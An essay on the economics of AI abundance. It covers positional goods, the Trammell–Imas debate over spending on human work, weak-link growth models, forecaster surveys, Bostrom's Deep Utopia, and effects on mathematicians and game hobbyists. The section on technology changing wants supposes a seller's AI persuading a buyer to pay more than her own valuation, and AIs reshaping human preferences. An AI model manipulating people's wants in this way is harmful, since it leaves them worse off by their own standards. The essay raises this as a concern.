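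Volunteering may face the same problem. Older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week tend to have better health and a stronger sense of purpose, and the benefits are greater when they feel appreciated. Marinescu cites the philosopher John Danaher's worry that automation could cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. A volunteer who delivers meals that a robot would have brought anyway might feel less useful. But the person she visits may want her company more than the meal, and a choir or football team needs its members even if machines can sing and play better.

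If work were no longer necessary, most people would depend on whoever provided their income. Chan and colleagues give the example of divorce after the age of fifty, when women's standard of living falls by an average of 45 percent and men's by 21 percent. Many of these women had given up paid work to raise children. In the Gulf states, generous public jobs coincided with high life satisfaction while oil revenue was plentiful. After the oil price fell in 2014, governments cut subsidies, and some repressed protests. People would have more reason to feel secure in their free time if they owned some of the machines or could vote out those who controlled the payments.

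## Unmet wants and future opportunity

People with security and free time would still have "unmet aspirations", a term that can mean three things. A resident of the automated town may want something she hasn't done yet, such as learning the cello. She may want something the town could never provide for everyone, such as being its best cellist. Or she may see an opportunity worth pursuing, such as writing a new kind of music.

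Permanent dissatisfaction would keep wants unmet, but it would not be desirable. If every resident of a town envied the others and could do nothing about it, the town would have many unmet wants and no worthwhile opportunities. The persistence of unmet wants is encouraging only if people also have something worth trying to do.

### Is there always something more to want?

Economists usually assume non-satiation, which means that however much a person has, some other combination of goods would make her better off. She may have all the bread she wants, as long as she would still like a little more of something else.

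The assumption is useful in theory. Someone who can always improve her situation will spend all her money sooner or later, because leaving any unspent would waste a chance to do better. The theorem that competitive markets lead to a Pareto efficient allocation also relies on it. If a rich man had everything he could want and money left over, giving the spare money to a poor woman would help her without hurting him, so the original allocation would be inefficient.

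But non-satiation, the idea that wants never run out, is only an assumption. Most people eventually spend nearly all their income, but they would do so whether their wants ran out at ten times that income or never ran out. Ohanian reproduced the fall in American working hours before 1929 by assuming that wants do run out.

Even if people are never fully satiated, more goods can eventually add almost nothing to their satisfaction. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), the economist Philip Trammell uses a formula in which *K* units of machine-made goods give a person a satisfaction of 10(1 − e^(−*K*)). Satisfaction keeps rising with *K* but never reaches 10. One unit gives 6.3 and ten units give 9.9995, so all further machine-made goods together would add less than 0.0005.

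### Ten people and one best seat

Some wants would remain unmet however much society produced, because they are for positional goods, whose value depends on other people having less of them or none. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he argued that growth cannot give everyone the things the rich have if those things are valuable partly because other people lack them.

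Suppose ten people want the best of ten seats at a concert. If all their incomes double, they can all bid twice as much, but the seat still holds one person. Machines could build a hall where even the worst seat has a better view than the best seat in the old one. That would satisfy people who just wanted to see the stage, but still only one person could sit in front of all the others. The ten could take turns, but each would then have the best seat at only one concert in ten.

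Competition for positions can also waste resources. Suppose the ten people compete for a prize worth 100 to each of them, and each person's chance of winning equals her share of everyone's total spending. If the other nine spend 81 between them, someone who spends *x* expects to gain

100*x*/(81 + *x*) − *x*

This is highest when *x* is 9, so each of them spends 9 and they spend 90 in total. Each has a one in ten chance of winning 100, which is worth 10, so after spending 9 each expects to gain only 1. If they had drawn lots instead, each would have expected to gain 10.

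Trammell lists lawsuits, marketing and military spending among the contests that could keep absorbing wealth. If much of the town's output went into them, people would always want more, as Keynes feared they would with relative needs, and hardly anyone would be better off.

### When sellers profit from leaving people out

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) proposes that people want something more when others want it but can't have it. In one experiment, people bid for a specially designed T-shirt. When the experimenter announced that a random group would not be allowed to buy one, the rest were willing to pay nearly 50 percent more. The exclusion was random, so it gave them no information about the shirt's quality.

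In another experiment, 100 people stated how much they would pay for an art print if everyone could buy one, and how much if only 60 of them, chosen at random, could. The median amount was 50 percent higher when some people were excluded. As long as each print cost at least $2 to make, a seller would have earned more by turning 40 people away than by letting everyone buy.

T-shirts and prints are small purchases, so these results may not apply to people's larger ambitions. But they show how a firm that optimises for profit could deliberately create unmet wants. Such wants would support the persistence claim as worded, though few of its defenders would welcome them.

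Whole societies can also organise themselves around rank. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier expects relationships to matter more in a world without work, and this worries her. One of her examples is the duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV, who spent much of his life disputing matters such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. Another is a group of upper-class women in an American city in 1984, who spent their time raising money for charities and keeping their social circle exclusive. Most enjoyed it, but they cared little whether the charities achieved anything.

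Collier calls the women's lives small rather than bad. She also points out that the courtiers inherited centuries of feudal custom, so a society without work need not end up like Versailles. But her examples are a warning that people can have wealth, leisure and endless unmet wants and still find little worth doing.

### Why spending might move to human work

The economist Alex Imas is more hopeful about what people will want. He expects spending to move towards relational goods, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, live performance and hospitality, where the human provider is part of the appeal.

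His argument starts with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now. Machines made food much cheaper, but people could eat only so much more, so they spent the savings on other things. Workers moved into manufacturing and then services.

One reason for such shifts is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. Suppose a chair and a haircut each take an hour of work and cost $20. If chair makers become ten times as productive and chairs still cost $20, competition for workers could raise wages to $200 an hour. Barbers would leave to make chairs unless they earned about as much, so a haircut would cost as much as ten chairs. If people kept buying equal numbers of both, haircuts would rise from half of their spending on the two to 91 percent.

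The disease alone would not protect barbers from full automation. Their pay rises in this example because chair makers want to hire them. If machines made all the chairs, barbers would depend entirely on customers who wanted a human to cut their hair.

Imas therefore relies more on the income effect, meaning that people want different things as they get richer. He cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that income effects, rather than changes in relative prices, explain more than 75 percent of past shifts between sectors. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

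Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44 percent in value when there was only one copy instead of many, and an AI-made print gained 21 percent. But in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that scarcity made no difference to the value of the AI print. On either account, exclusivity seems to matter more for human art.

These results are weaker evidence for nursing or teaching. The experiment measured how much people value having something that few others have, and a nurse's kindness doesn't help a patient more when other patients go without it. Imas told Patel that buyers of a unique print may feel a connection with the artist, which is closer to what a nurse provides. But the bids alone don't distinguish that connection from the pleasure of exclusivity.

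Relational goods are not always positional. Everyone in the town could have a good friend or a patient teacher. But if each resident wants three hours a day of somebody's undivided attention, residents must also give three hours a day on average, however many machines they own.

### Trammell's challenge

Trammell accepts that spending on human work could come to dominate the economy, but he does not expect it to. A slightly more general version of his formula makes his argument easiest to follow. In this version, *K* units of machine-made goods give people satisfaction of *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)), where *N* is the most that such goods could ever provide. Human-provided goods give 1 − e^(−*L*), and their quantity *L* stays at 1 because the number of people does not grow.

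In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit would bring. That is e^(−*K*/*N*) for machine-made goods and e^(−1) for human-provided ones. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives total spending, so human-provided goods receive this share:

e^(−1) ÷ (e^(−1) + *K*e^(−*K*/*N*))

The result depends on whether machines only make more of the same goods, which keeps *N* at 10, or also invent new ones, which raises *N*:

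| Quantity of machine-made goods (*K*) | Human share if *N* stays at 10 | Human share if *N* grows in line with *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 30 | 20% | 3% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Without new inventions, people soon have all the machine-made goods they could want and spend nearly all their money on what other people provide, but the share of spending that goes to people shrinks towards zero if there are enough new inventions.

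Trammell thinks history looks more like the last column. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who reasons that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and will then spend all their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers' share of the economy is still close to zero, mainly because people invented cars, phones and many other things to buy. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation together account for 1.1 percent of national income, slightly less than mining.

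He also argues that human work will have to compete for people's time. If machines provide far better entertainment, many people might not go to even a free concert.

Imas replies that factories displaced craftsmen when most people were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods, and that richer people might choose differently. He points to billionaires, who spend heavily on handmade clothes, original art and personal service. Trammell objects that this compares rich and poor people living at the same time, who can buy the same inventions. Rich people in medieval England spent heavily on servants and musicians, but their spending would have been a poor guide to how ordinary Americans spend money today.

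Trammell's objection is strong. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in education, care, hospitality and similar work, but many of them exist because machines can't yet do them, so the number does not measure how much people would pay to keep a human. Imas acknowledges that economists lack data on this. He claims only that human work could remain a substantial part of the economy even if workers' overall share of income falls.

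The two economists disagree mainly about who will be paid, but both give reasons to expect unmet wants. People will want more human attention than others have time to give if Imas is right, and the latest inventions if Trammell is right. Wants would run out only if inventions stopped adding much to people's lives and everyone had as much attention and status as they wanted.

### Will people go on preferring human work?

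People often can't tell human work from a machine's. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses a test in which 11,123 people judged whether pictures came from a human or from AI. According to its full title, people who love a piece of AI art think a human made it. The two pictures people most often named as favourites both came from AI, and even respondents who rated AI art lowest picked AI-made favourites.

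This suggests that people care whether a human made the art, but that believing so may be enough for them to enjoy it. A market for human art would depend on trustworthy labels, since a dishonest seller could charge the same premium for a machine's work. Such fraud is harder in a hospital or a classroom, at least until robots can pass for people.

A preference for human work can also last but have little effect on what people choose. Trammell notes that some people pay extra for champagne from Champagne, yet newer drinks have taken a growing share of the market. A patient might prefer a human doctor when a machine is equally good, but choose the machine if it is much more likely to save her life. The preference will probably hold up best where human participation is the point of the activity, as in sport. People still spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, even though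 computers play better.

### How many opportunities are left?

An unmet want becomes an opportunity when someone can do something worthwhile about it. The economist Paul Romer argues that people underestimate how much remains to discover, because they don't appreciate how quickly the number of possible combinations grows. A factory process with only 20 steps can run in

20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸

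different orders. Someone who had tried one every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a fifth of them.

Fast computers change this less than one might expect. A million of them, each checking a billion orders a second, would finish the 20-step problem in about 40 minutes but would need more than eight billion years for 30 steps.

But most combinations are worthless, like icing a cake before baking it. If one order in a trillion were an improvement, the 20-step process would still offer about 2.4 million improvements, though random testing would take an average of a trillion attempts to find each one. Many of the improvements might also be trivial variations on the same idea. Romer's arithmetic shows that untried combinations remain, but it doesn't show whether they are worth trying.

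The physicist Rikab Gambhir raises a similar problem in *Why are we even doing all this?* (2026), a satire about AI companies producing hundreds of mathematical results that nobody can understand. He refers to a 1941 story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library that holds every possible book. The library includes every great work ever written, but the librarians have almost no chance of finding one because nearly all the books are gibberish.

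Another objection is that good ideas may be getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is a sign that discoveries take more work, not that they are running out, and AI could supply many more researchers. But as the easy discoveries are made, a person working without machines has less chance of making a new one.

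Physical resources are finite too. Hanson's figure of 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy implies a limit on how much anyone can build, but even a small amount of matter can be arranged to store any one of more songs than people could ever hear. Nor does anyone need an infinite supply of opportunities. A person who lives eighty years has about 29,000 days and needs only enough good projects to fill them.

The harder question for her is whether machines will get to those projects first. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), the mathematician Po-Shen Loh concludes that there will not be enough people for all the jobs that need doing. That is reassuring only if machines cannot do those jobs as well as people can. If they can, people will still have plenty of unsolved problems to work on, but others may not need their answers.

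### What did mathematicians lose?

Mathematicians faced this question in September 2026, when OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people have said of chess and Go.

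*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after the announcement, contains a statement by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object that companies treat these problems as a benchmark, when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

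The result was a gain, since mathematicians now have an answer they lacked. But 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, explains why the medallists think an answer is not enough. In the past, solving a famous problem usually meant finding a new method, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it. This process may break down if companies announce answers faster than people can absorb them.

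Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that people who lack understanding can't work out which questions to ask. By this argument, a society that collected answers without understanding them would eventually find the answers less useful.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Interpreting what an AI produces may take many mathematicians, but he does not think that is necessarily bad. If he is right, AI creates opportunities for understanding faster than it uses them up.

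The challenge is harder to replace for people who want to be first. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, most loves solving hard problems before anybody else does. Being first is a positional good, because each problem can have only one first solution. If a machine has already solved a problem, someone who enjoys the difficulty can still ignore the machine's solution and work on the problem herself, but she can't be the first to solve it. New problems will help her only if she can solve them before machines do.

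The medallists also worry about their community, especially its students, who develop their abilities by solving problems. Students have always practised on problems whose answers their teachers knew, so early training could probably continue. But students may be less willing to spend years preparing for research if they expect a machine to finish it first. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Lior Pachter (2026) replies that mathematicians were not looking after students and ideas very well even before AI arrived. If so, treating students better would help with or without AI.

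### Why did a site for game hobbyists close?

A month later, on October 15, 2026, something similar happened to a hobby when decomp.dev, a website that tracked volunteers' progress in decompiling many video games, announced that it was closing. Decompiling a program means reconstructing its source code, the version that people can read and edit, from the finished product. Volunteers do this with old games partly so that the games can run on new machines. Koebler reported for the news site 404 Media that this was once "brutally difficult" but that AI now does it with ease (*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, 2026).

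Here too, people lost something other than the result. Anyone who only wanted to play an old game on a new computer is better off, because more games will be available sooner.

According to Koebler's headline, the community shut down because AI had made the work too easy. Machines could also use up this opportunity, because there are only so many old games. A hobbyist can still rebuild a game by hand, but her work will matter less to other people if a finished version already exists.

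But the site's operator, Luke Street, gave reasons that had more to do with how people behaved. He complained about low-effort AI contributions and about people making their own copies of existing projects, according to Adam (2026) in *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren*. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes the complaint that AI had "broken the community aspect" of the hobby. Volunteers had shared their work openly, which was harder to enjoy once strangers could run it through an AI and release the result.

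The closure was also only partial at first. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) explains that the site removed its public list and stopped accepting new projects, but kept tracking existing ones on their own pages. Members could carry on, but newcomers lost an easy way to find the projects. By November, some other decompilation groups had given up altogether, according to *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026).

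Chess players kept their community by banning computer help during competitions. That was fairly easy, because nobody needs the result of a chess game for anything else. Decompilation hobbyists could also agree to work by hand, but they would need a way to detect cheating, and they would have to care more about solving the puzzle than about being the ones who gave everybody the game.

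## Could abundance make present society unrecognisable?

AI changed one part of life for mathematicians and game hobbyists, while their wages, rents and families stayed much the same. Some opponents of the persistence claim expect great abundance to change far more, so that wages, prices, careers and households as people now know them would no longer organise life. On this view, people could still have free time and some things could still be scarce. A medieval peasant who visited a modern city would find both leisure and scarcity there, but could not have predicted how its inhabitants spend their days.

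Three tests make "unrecognisable" more precise:

1. Most people's income no longer comes mainly from work.
2. Human effort no longer achieves anything that machines could not.
3. Technology changes human wants or human bodies.

A society can meet one of these tests without meeting the others, and each matters to the persistence claim for a different reason. If income stops coming from work, people who own nothing could lose their affordability margins. If effort achieves nothing, people could lose their worthwhile opportunities. If technology changes what people want, the whole claim becomes harder to judge, because bargains, enjoyment and aspiration all depend on those wants.

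The heads of AI companies have forecast very large changes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 prediction by Sam Altman of OpenAI that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear while society gains unprecedented wealth. It also cites a warning from the same year by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that many AI chief executives expect a century of progress in the next few years. Unemployment at the level Amodei describes would be a severe shock, but it would fall well short of the income test because at least 80 percent of the labour force would still have jobs.

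### Can an economy run without workers?

Korinek argues in his lecture *The economics of transformative AI* that an economy could run without human labour. This is easiest to see if machines can build more machines. Suppose the automated town has 1,000 of them. Each produces enough in a year to build 0.3 of another machine, and 5 percent of the machines wear out. If the owners reinvest half of the output, they build 150 machines and lose 50, so the stock grows by 10 percent a year. People can consume the other half. In general,

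growth = (share of output reinvested × output per machine) − share of machines that wear out

This formula includes neither workers nor customers. If the owners reinvested everything, the town would grow by 25 percent a year and nobody would consume anything. The owners in Frase's replicator story had to give their customers an income, but owners who can trade with each other or build more machines may not need mass customers. In a 2024 model by Korinek, cited by Karger and colleagues, productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

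Restrepo (2025) shows in a theoretical chapter how the income test could be met even if people kept working. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, computers take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work. Labour's share of national income then approaches zero.

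Wages need not approach zero even if labour's share of income does. In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage ends up equal to what the computing power needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere. If the town's wages stay at 10 while machine income rises from 10 to 990, labour's share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent.

### Why a few human tasks could hold back growth

The outcome is very different if some human work remains essential. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. For example, a clinic that gets free, instant scans still can't treat many more patients without more nurses.

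Their key number is σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. (It is a different quantity from the σ in the model of working hours.) Output depends on the amounts *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on of each task:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ − 1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is below 1, an infinite amount of one task still leaves total output finite. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share *s* of national income, and machines become infinitely good at them while nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

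(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, but the result is very sensitive to this choice:

| Tasks that machines do perfectly | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third of income) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

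Because the calculation assumes that "nothing else changes", it leaves the displaced office workers idle. In Jones and Tonetti's example, cognitive work makes up half of all labour, so if all the displaced workers could do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them, the labour available for those jobs would double. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19 percent. Many could not switch so easily, but 19 percent is too low if any of them can.

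Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread over time. Automation helps people find new ideas, the ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run the model once with machines improving as they have across American business, and once with machines everywhere improving as fast as they have in the computer industry:

| | Like business in general | Like the computer industry |
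|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual improvement, compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Infinite income is a sign that the equations have stopped describing anything real, but growth would be extremely fast before that point.

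In the business simulation, whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. After that, if machines can do every task, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth falls back towards the slow rate at which people improve, and nearly all income goes to workers. So we could not tell from slow growth over the next few decades which future to expect.

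This also explains why Restrepo reaches the opposite conclusion about wages. In his model, the economy can grow without the tasks left to people. A nurse whom every clinic needs can command a large share of its income. People may enjoy hearing a singer, but she lacks that bargaining power because the rest of production can continue without her.

The simulations rest on some shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in the past, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half as high, the lower bound on machines' annual advantage over people in business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Their figure for how fast people improve, 0.5 percent a year, comes from introspection. The computer-industry simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, well above recent American growth of about 2.4 percent.

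Critics mainly dispute how quickly automation will happen. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects machines to take over tasks much earlier than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists treat as a serious limit on growth.

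Weak links delay the benefits of AI but could make some dangers arrive sooner. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Someone with an AI that is superb at software could do great harm by hacking the financial system, long before AI can run a hospital.

### What economists and forecasters expect by 2050

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked what respondents expected overall, and what they would expect if AI could surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These are the median forecasts for the United States, with growth averaged over 2045–49 and participation for 2050:

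| | Growth, overall | Growth, if AI advances rapidly | Adults in the labour force, overall | Adults in the labour force, if AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The participation rate was 62.6 percent in January 2025. Even with rapid AI progress, all four groups expected more than half of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. Most respondents therefore did not expect American society to meet the income test by then.

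The economists gave rapid progress only a 14 percent chance. They might give a higher figure now, because the survey closed before some of 2026's largest advances, including the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. But a higher figure would not necessarily change the effects they expect rapid progress to have. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they differed on AI's economic effects, and much less because they differed on how fast AI would improve.

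The economists explained their modest forecasts by citing the decades electricity and computers took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. They were also very unsure. If AI advances rapidly, the median economist's 80 percent range is 1 to 7 percent for growth and 45.5 to 61 percent for participation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the reasoning of those who forecast the highest growth by 2030. A few argued that American GDP might stop being a useful measure, or that the United States might no longer exist. A median forecast cannot show that kind of change, because a question about a country's growth rate only makes sense if the country still exists.

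The economist Tyler Cowen expects society to adjust slowly because people and their institutions will limit the pace of change. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he guessed that AI might add half a percentage point a year to growth. After forty years, that would make a country about 22 percent richer than it would otherwise be.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organisational change to set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They think people too often stop there instead of asking whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They call for "dramatic institutional change", so their argument does not imply that society will stay as it is.

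Slow change can still lead to an unrecognisable society. Each generation since the Middle Ages could understand its parents' way of life, but a medieval peasant would be lost in a modern city. The argument about weak links and slow institutions gives us good reason to doubt that people now in middle age will see a society without wages, but much less reason to doubt that their great-grandchildren will.

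### When effort has no practical purpose

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about that more distant future. Bostrom assumes that people have managed to control AI and share its benefits, so that he can ask what they would then live for. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, describes how Bostrom moves through increasingly radical kinds of utopia:

- Post-scarcity and post-work: goods are plentiful and machines do the jobs. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes this as AI doing all economically valuable work at almost no cost.
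- Post-instrumental: there is almost nothing a person can do that AI can't do better.
- Plastic: technology can reshape anything, including people's bodies and states of mind.

In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem. People could fill their time with hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation, and schools could teach them how. Finding purpose is much harder when effort outside work becomes pointless too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, or to study if AI could put knowledge straight into their brains. Bostrom imagines machines that raise children so well that a parent would be "slightly harming" a child by taking over.

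In the 2024 Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia*, Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Having to earn rent and brush their teeth gives structure to people's days. He suggests several things that could provide this structure instead.

The simplest is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily. It could accompany something worth attending to, such as beauty or the understanding of a truth. People could also set themselves artificial goals. A golfer could carry the ball to each of the eighteen holes, but her goal includes the rule that she must use a club. Similarly, someone in utopia could decide to climb a mountain without help from machines.

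Bostrom thinks less arbitrary purposes would also survive, because people care who does things. Suppose Ada wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants Ada to write the speech for his wedding herself. An AI might write a better speech, but only Ada can give Ben what he wants. Similarly, robots that performed a community's rituals would not keep its traditions alive. Bostrom also expects people to notice "subtler values", such as honouring their ancestors, once urgent problems no longer distract them.

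These answers work best for people who value the activity itself. They are less helpful to a doctor who wanted to cure patients or a mathematician who wanted to be first. Ada's purpose also depends on Ben continuing to prefer her speech. Bostrom accepts that AI companions might become better friends than people. If Ben came to prefer one, Ada would lose both her friend and her purpose.

Hammerton thinks Bostrom leaves the hardest philosophical question open. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody could do if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this view systematically against its rivals, or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

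Even a post-instrumental world would have unmet wants, because some goods are positional. Bostrom's example is two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht. Neither could get a longer one by working, since machines would do any job better and more cheaply, and nobody would pay a human to do it. In the model of working hours, people stop working when they have enough, but in Bostrom's world they could stop while still wanting more.

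### When technology can change what people want

In a plastic world, the yacht owners could also each remove their wish for the longest yacht. Technology could then end unmet aspiration without producing anything. This is the clearest way optimisation might make that part of the persistence claim false. Each owner would still have to choose this, however, and may not want to stop caring about having the longest yacht.

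Machines could also change what people want without brain surgery. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, published in February 2026, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AIs to a five-year-old with her parents. The parents can change many of the child's preferences, often just by explaining consequences or showing her something new. Kulveit suggests that people might need legal protection from interference with their minds.

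If wants can change this easily, an affordability margin may no longer show that someone is better off. Suppose a resident would pay at most 4 for a good, but a seller's AI persuades her that it is worth 10, and she buys it for 8. She has gained 2 by her new valuation but lost 4 by her old one. Advertisers already attempt this, but an AI that knew her well might succeed far more often.

### Do economists assume too much?

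Preferences are one of several things that Kulveit thinks economists wrongly hold fixed. In his view, they change the numbers in their models while assuming that the basic structure of society will stay the same. He gives these examples:

- Economists usually assume that property is secure. In practice, ownership is often an entry in a database, and it means something only if a state is willing and able to enforce it.
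- They treat labour as something people do and capital as something people own. AI could make decisions and learn like a worker, but its owner could also buy and copy it like a machine.
- They assume that consumers are human. If AIs owned property and had goals of their own, their spending might also count as consumption.
- They assume they can count the firms or people competing in a market. It is unclear how to count AIs that can copy themselves and merge.

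Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage, and it may not even guarantee a job. In Kulveit's example, the principle is consistent with wages of one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which is less than a tenth of a cent an hour at the American federal minimum of $7.25. Explaining a task to a person would then cost more than her work was worth, so nobody would hire her.

Kulveit supports his criticism with a calculation. Suppose a forecast ignores ten questions, each of which could overturn it, and the usual assumption has a 60 percent chance of being right each time. The chance that all ten assumptions are right is

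0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent

This exaggerates the problem if the assumptions tend to be true or false together. For example, if secure property, stable firms and human control of AI all depend on whether governments keep working, the chance that all three hold could be close to 60 percent. A forecast can also be right even if an assumption it relies on is wrong.

Economists can reply that a model is supposed to isolate one mechanism and leave out the rest. One reader told Kulveit that models predicting explosive growth, or a shrinking share of income for workers, do not seem to fail just because some consumers are AIs. Kulveit accepts narrow models whose authors state clearly where they apply, but he complains that people then repeat the results as forecasts without the conditions. He praises Korinek as a central example of an economist who avoids this mistake.

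Another reader, who works on the economics of advanced AI, explained that academic journals make the problem worse. Reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions, so an economist can publish a small change to a standard model much more easily than a new kind of model.

Economists can also point out that scarcity and exchange are very general. Robbins defined economics as a study of human behaviour, but his definition does not mention wages or firms, and the same reasoning applies to anything with several goals and limited means. An AI with limited electricity would face opportunity costs, and two such AIs could gain from trade. This is true, but it does not show that society would remain recognisable. People economised and traded in medieval villages and in the Soviet Union, where life was very different from life in a modern market economy.

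### Who would own the surplus?

Kulveit's point about property matters most if firms and governments no longer need people to work. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour will weaken society's incentives to care about people, while making those who already have power more effective and harder to remove. "Capital" here includes data centres and factories as well as money. The essay focuses more on how much influence people as a whole would keep than on inequality between them.

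People who do essential work have power that does not depend on anyone's goodwill. A general strike can stop an economy like the one Jones and Tonetti describe, because other tasks depend on human labour. If people in the automated town produce only 1 percent of output and nothing else depends on their work, the owners lose at most that 1 percent in a strike. A government with automated police would not need its citizens' cooperation to keep order, and one that taxed machines would not need to tax their wages.

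Residents could then lose their cheap goods and free time without any change in technology. An owner who controlled the food supply could raise its price, and a government could require people to spend their days queuing or doing pointless tasks to receive support. Efficiency would not prevent this if the people in charge wanted it.

Economists in the survey expected wealth to become more concentrated if AI advances rapidly. Their median forecast was that the richest tenth of American households would hold 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939. The average household in that tenth would then own 36 times as much as the average household outside it.

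A reader of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* objected that when people say money won't matter after AGI, they usually mean that saving it would be a poor way to prepare for such a future. Another reader replied that people should still plan for the futures that they can influence and that might last a long time. Neither argument removes the concern about human influence in general, since people's savings are safe only while those in power respect them.

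A more hopeful objection is that abundance would make it cheap to support everyone. If output per person rose fiftyfold, a government could guarantee everyone today's average income with 2 percent of output. People could also rely on their own investments or on charity. But as Krueger pointed out, the world already fails to prevent many deaths that it could afford to prevent, so people may not pay for this support even if it is cheap. Land rents could also rise so much that today's average income would no longer pay for a home.

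Hanson's comparison with retirees, whom workers don't rob, is somewhat reassuring, but retirees have relatives who work and vote, and most have worked themselves. Countries with oil may be a closer parallel, because their governments can raise money without relying much on workers. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. In several Gulf monarchies, citizens have received generous payments from rulers they have little power to remove.

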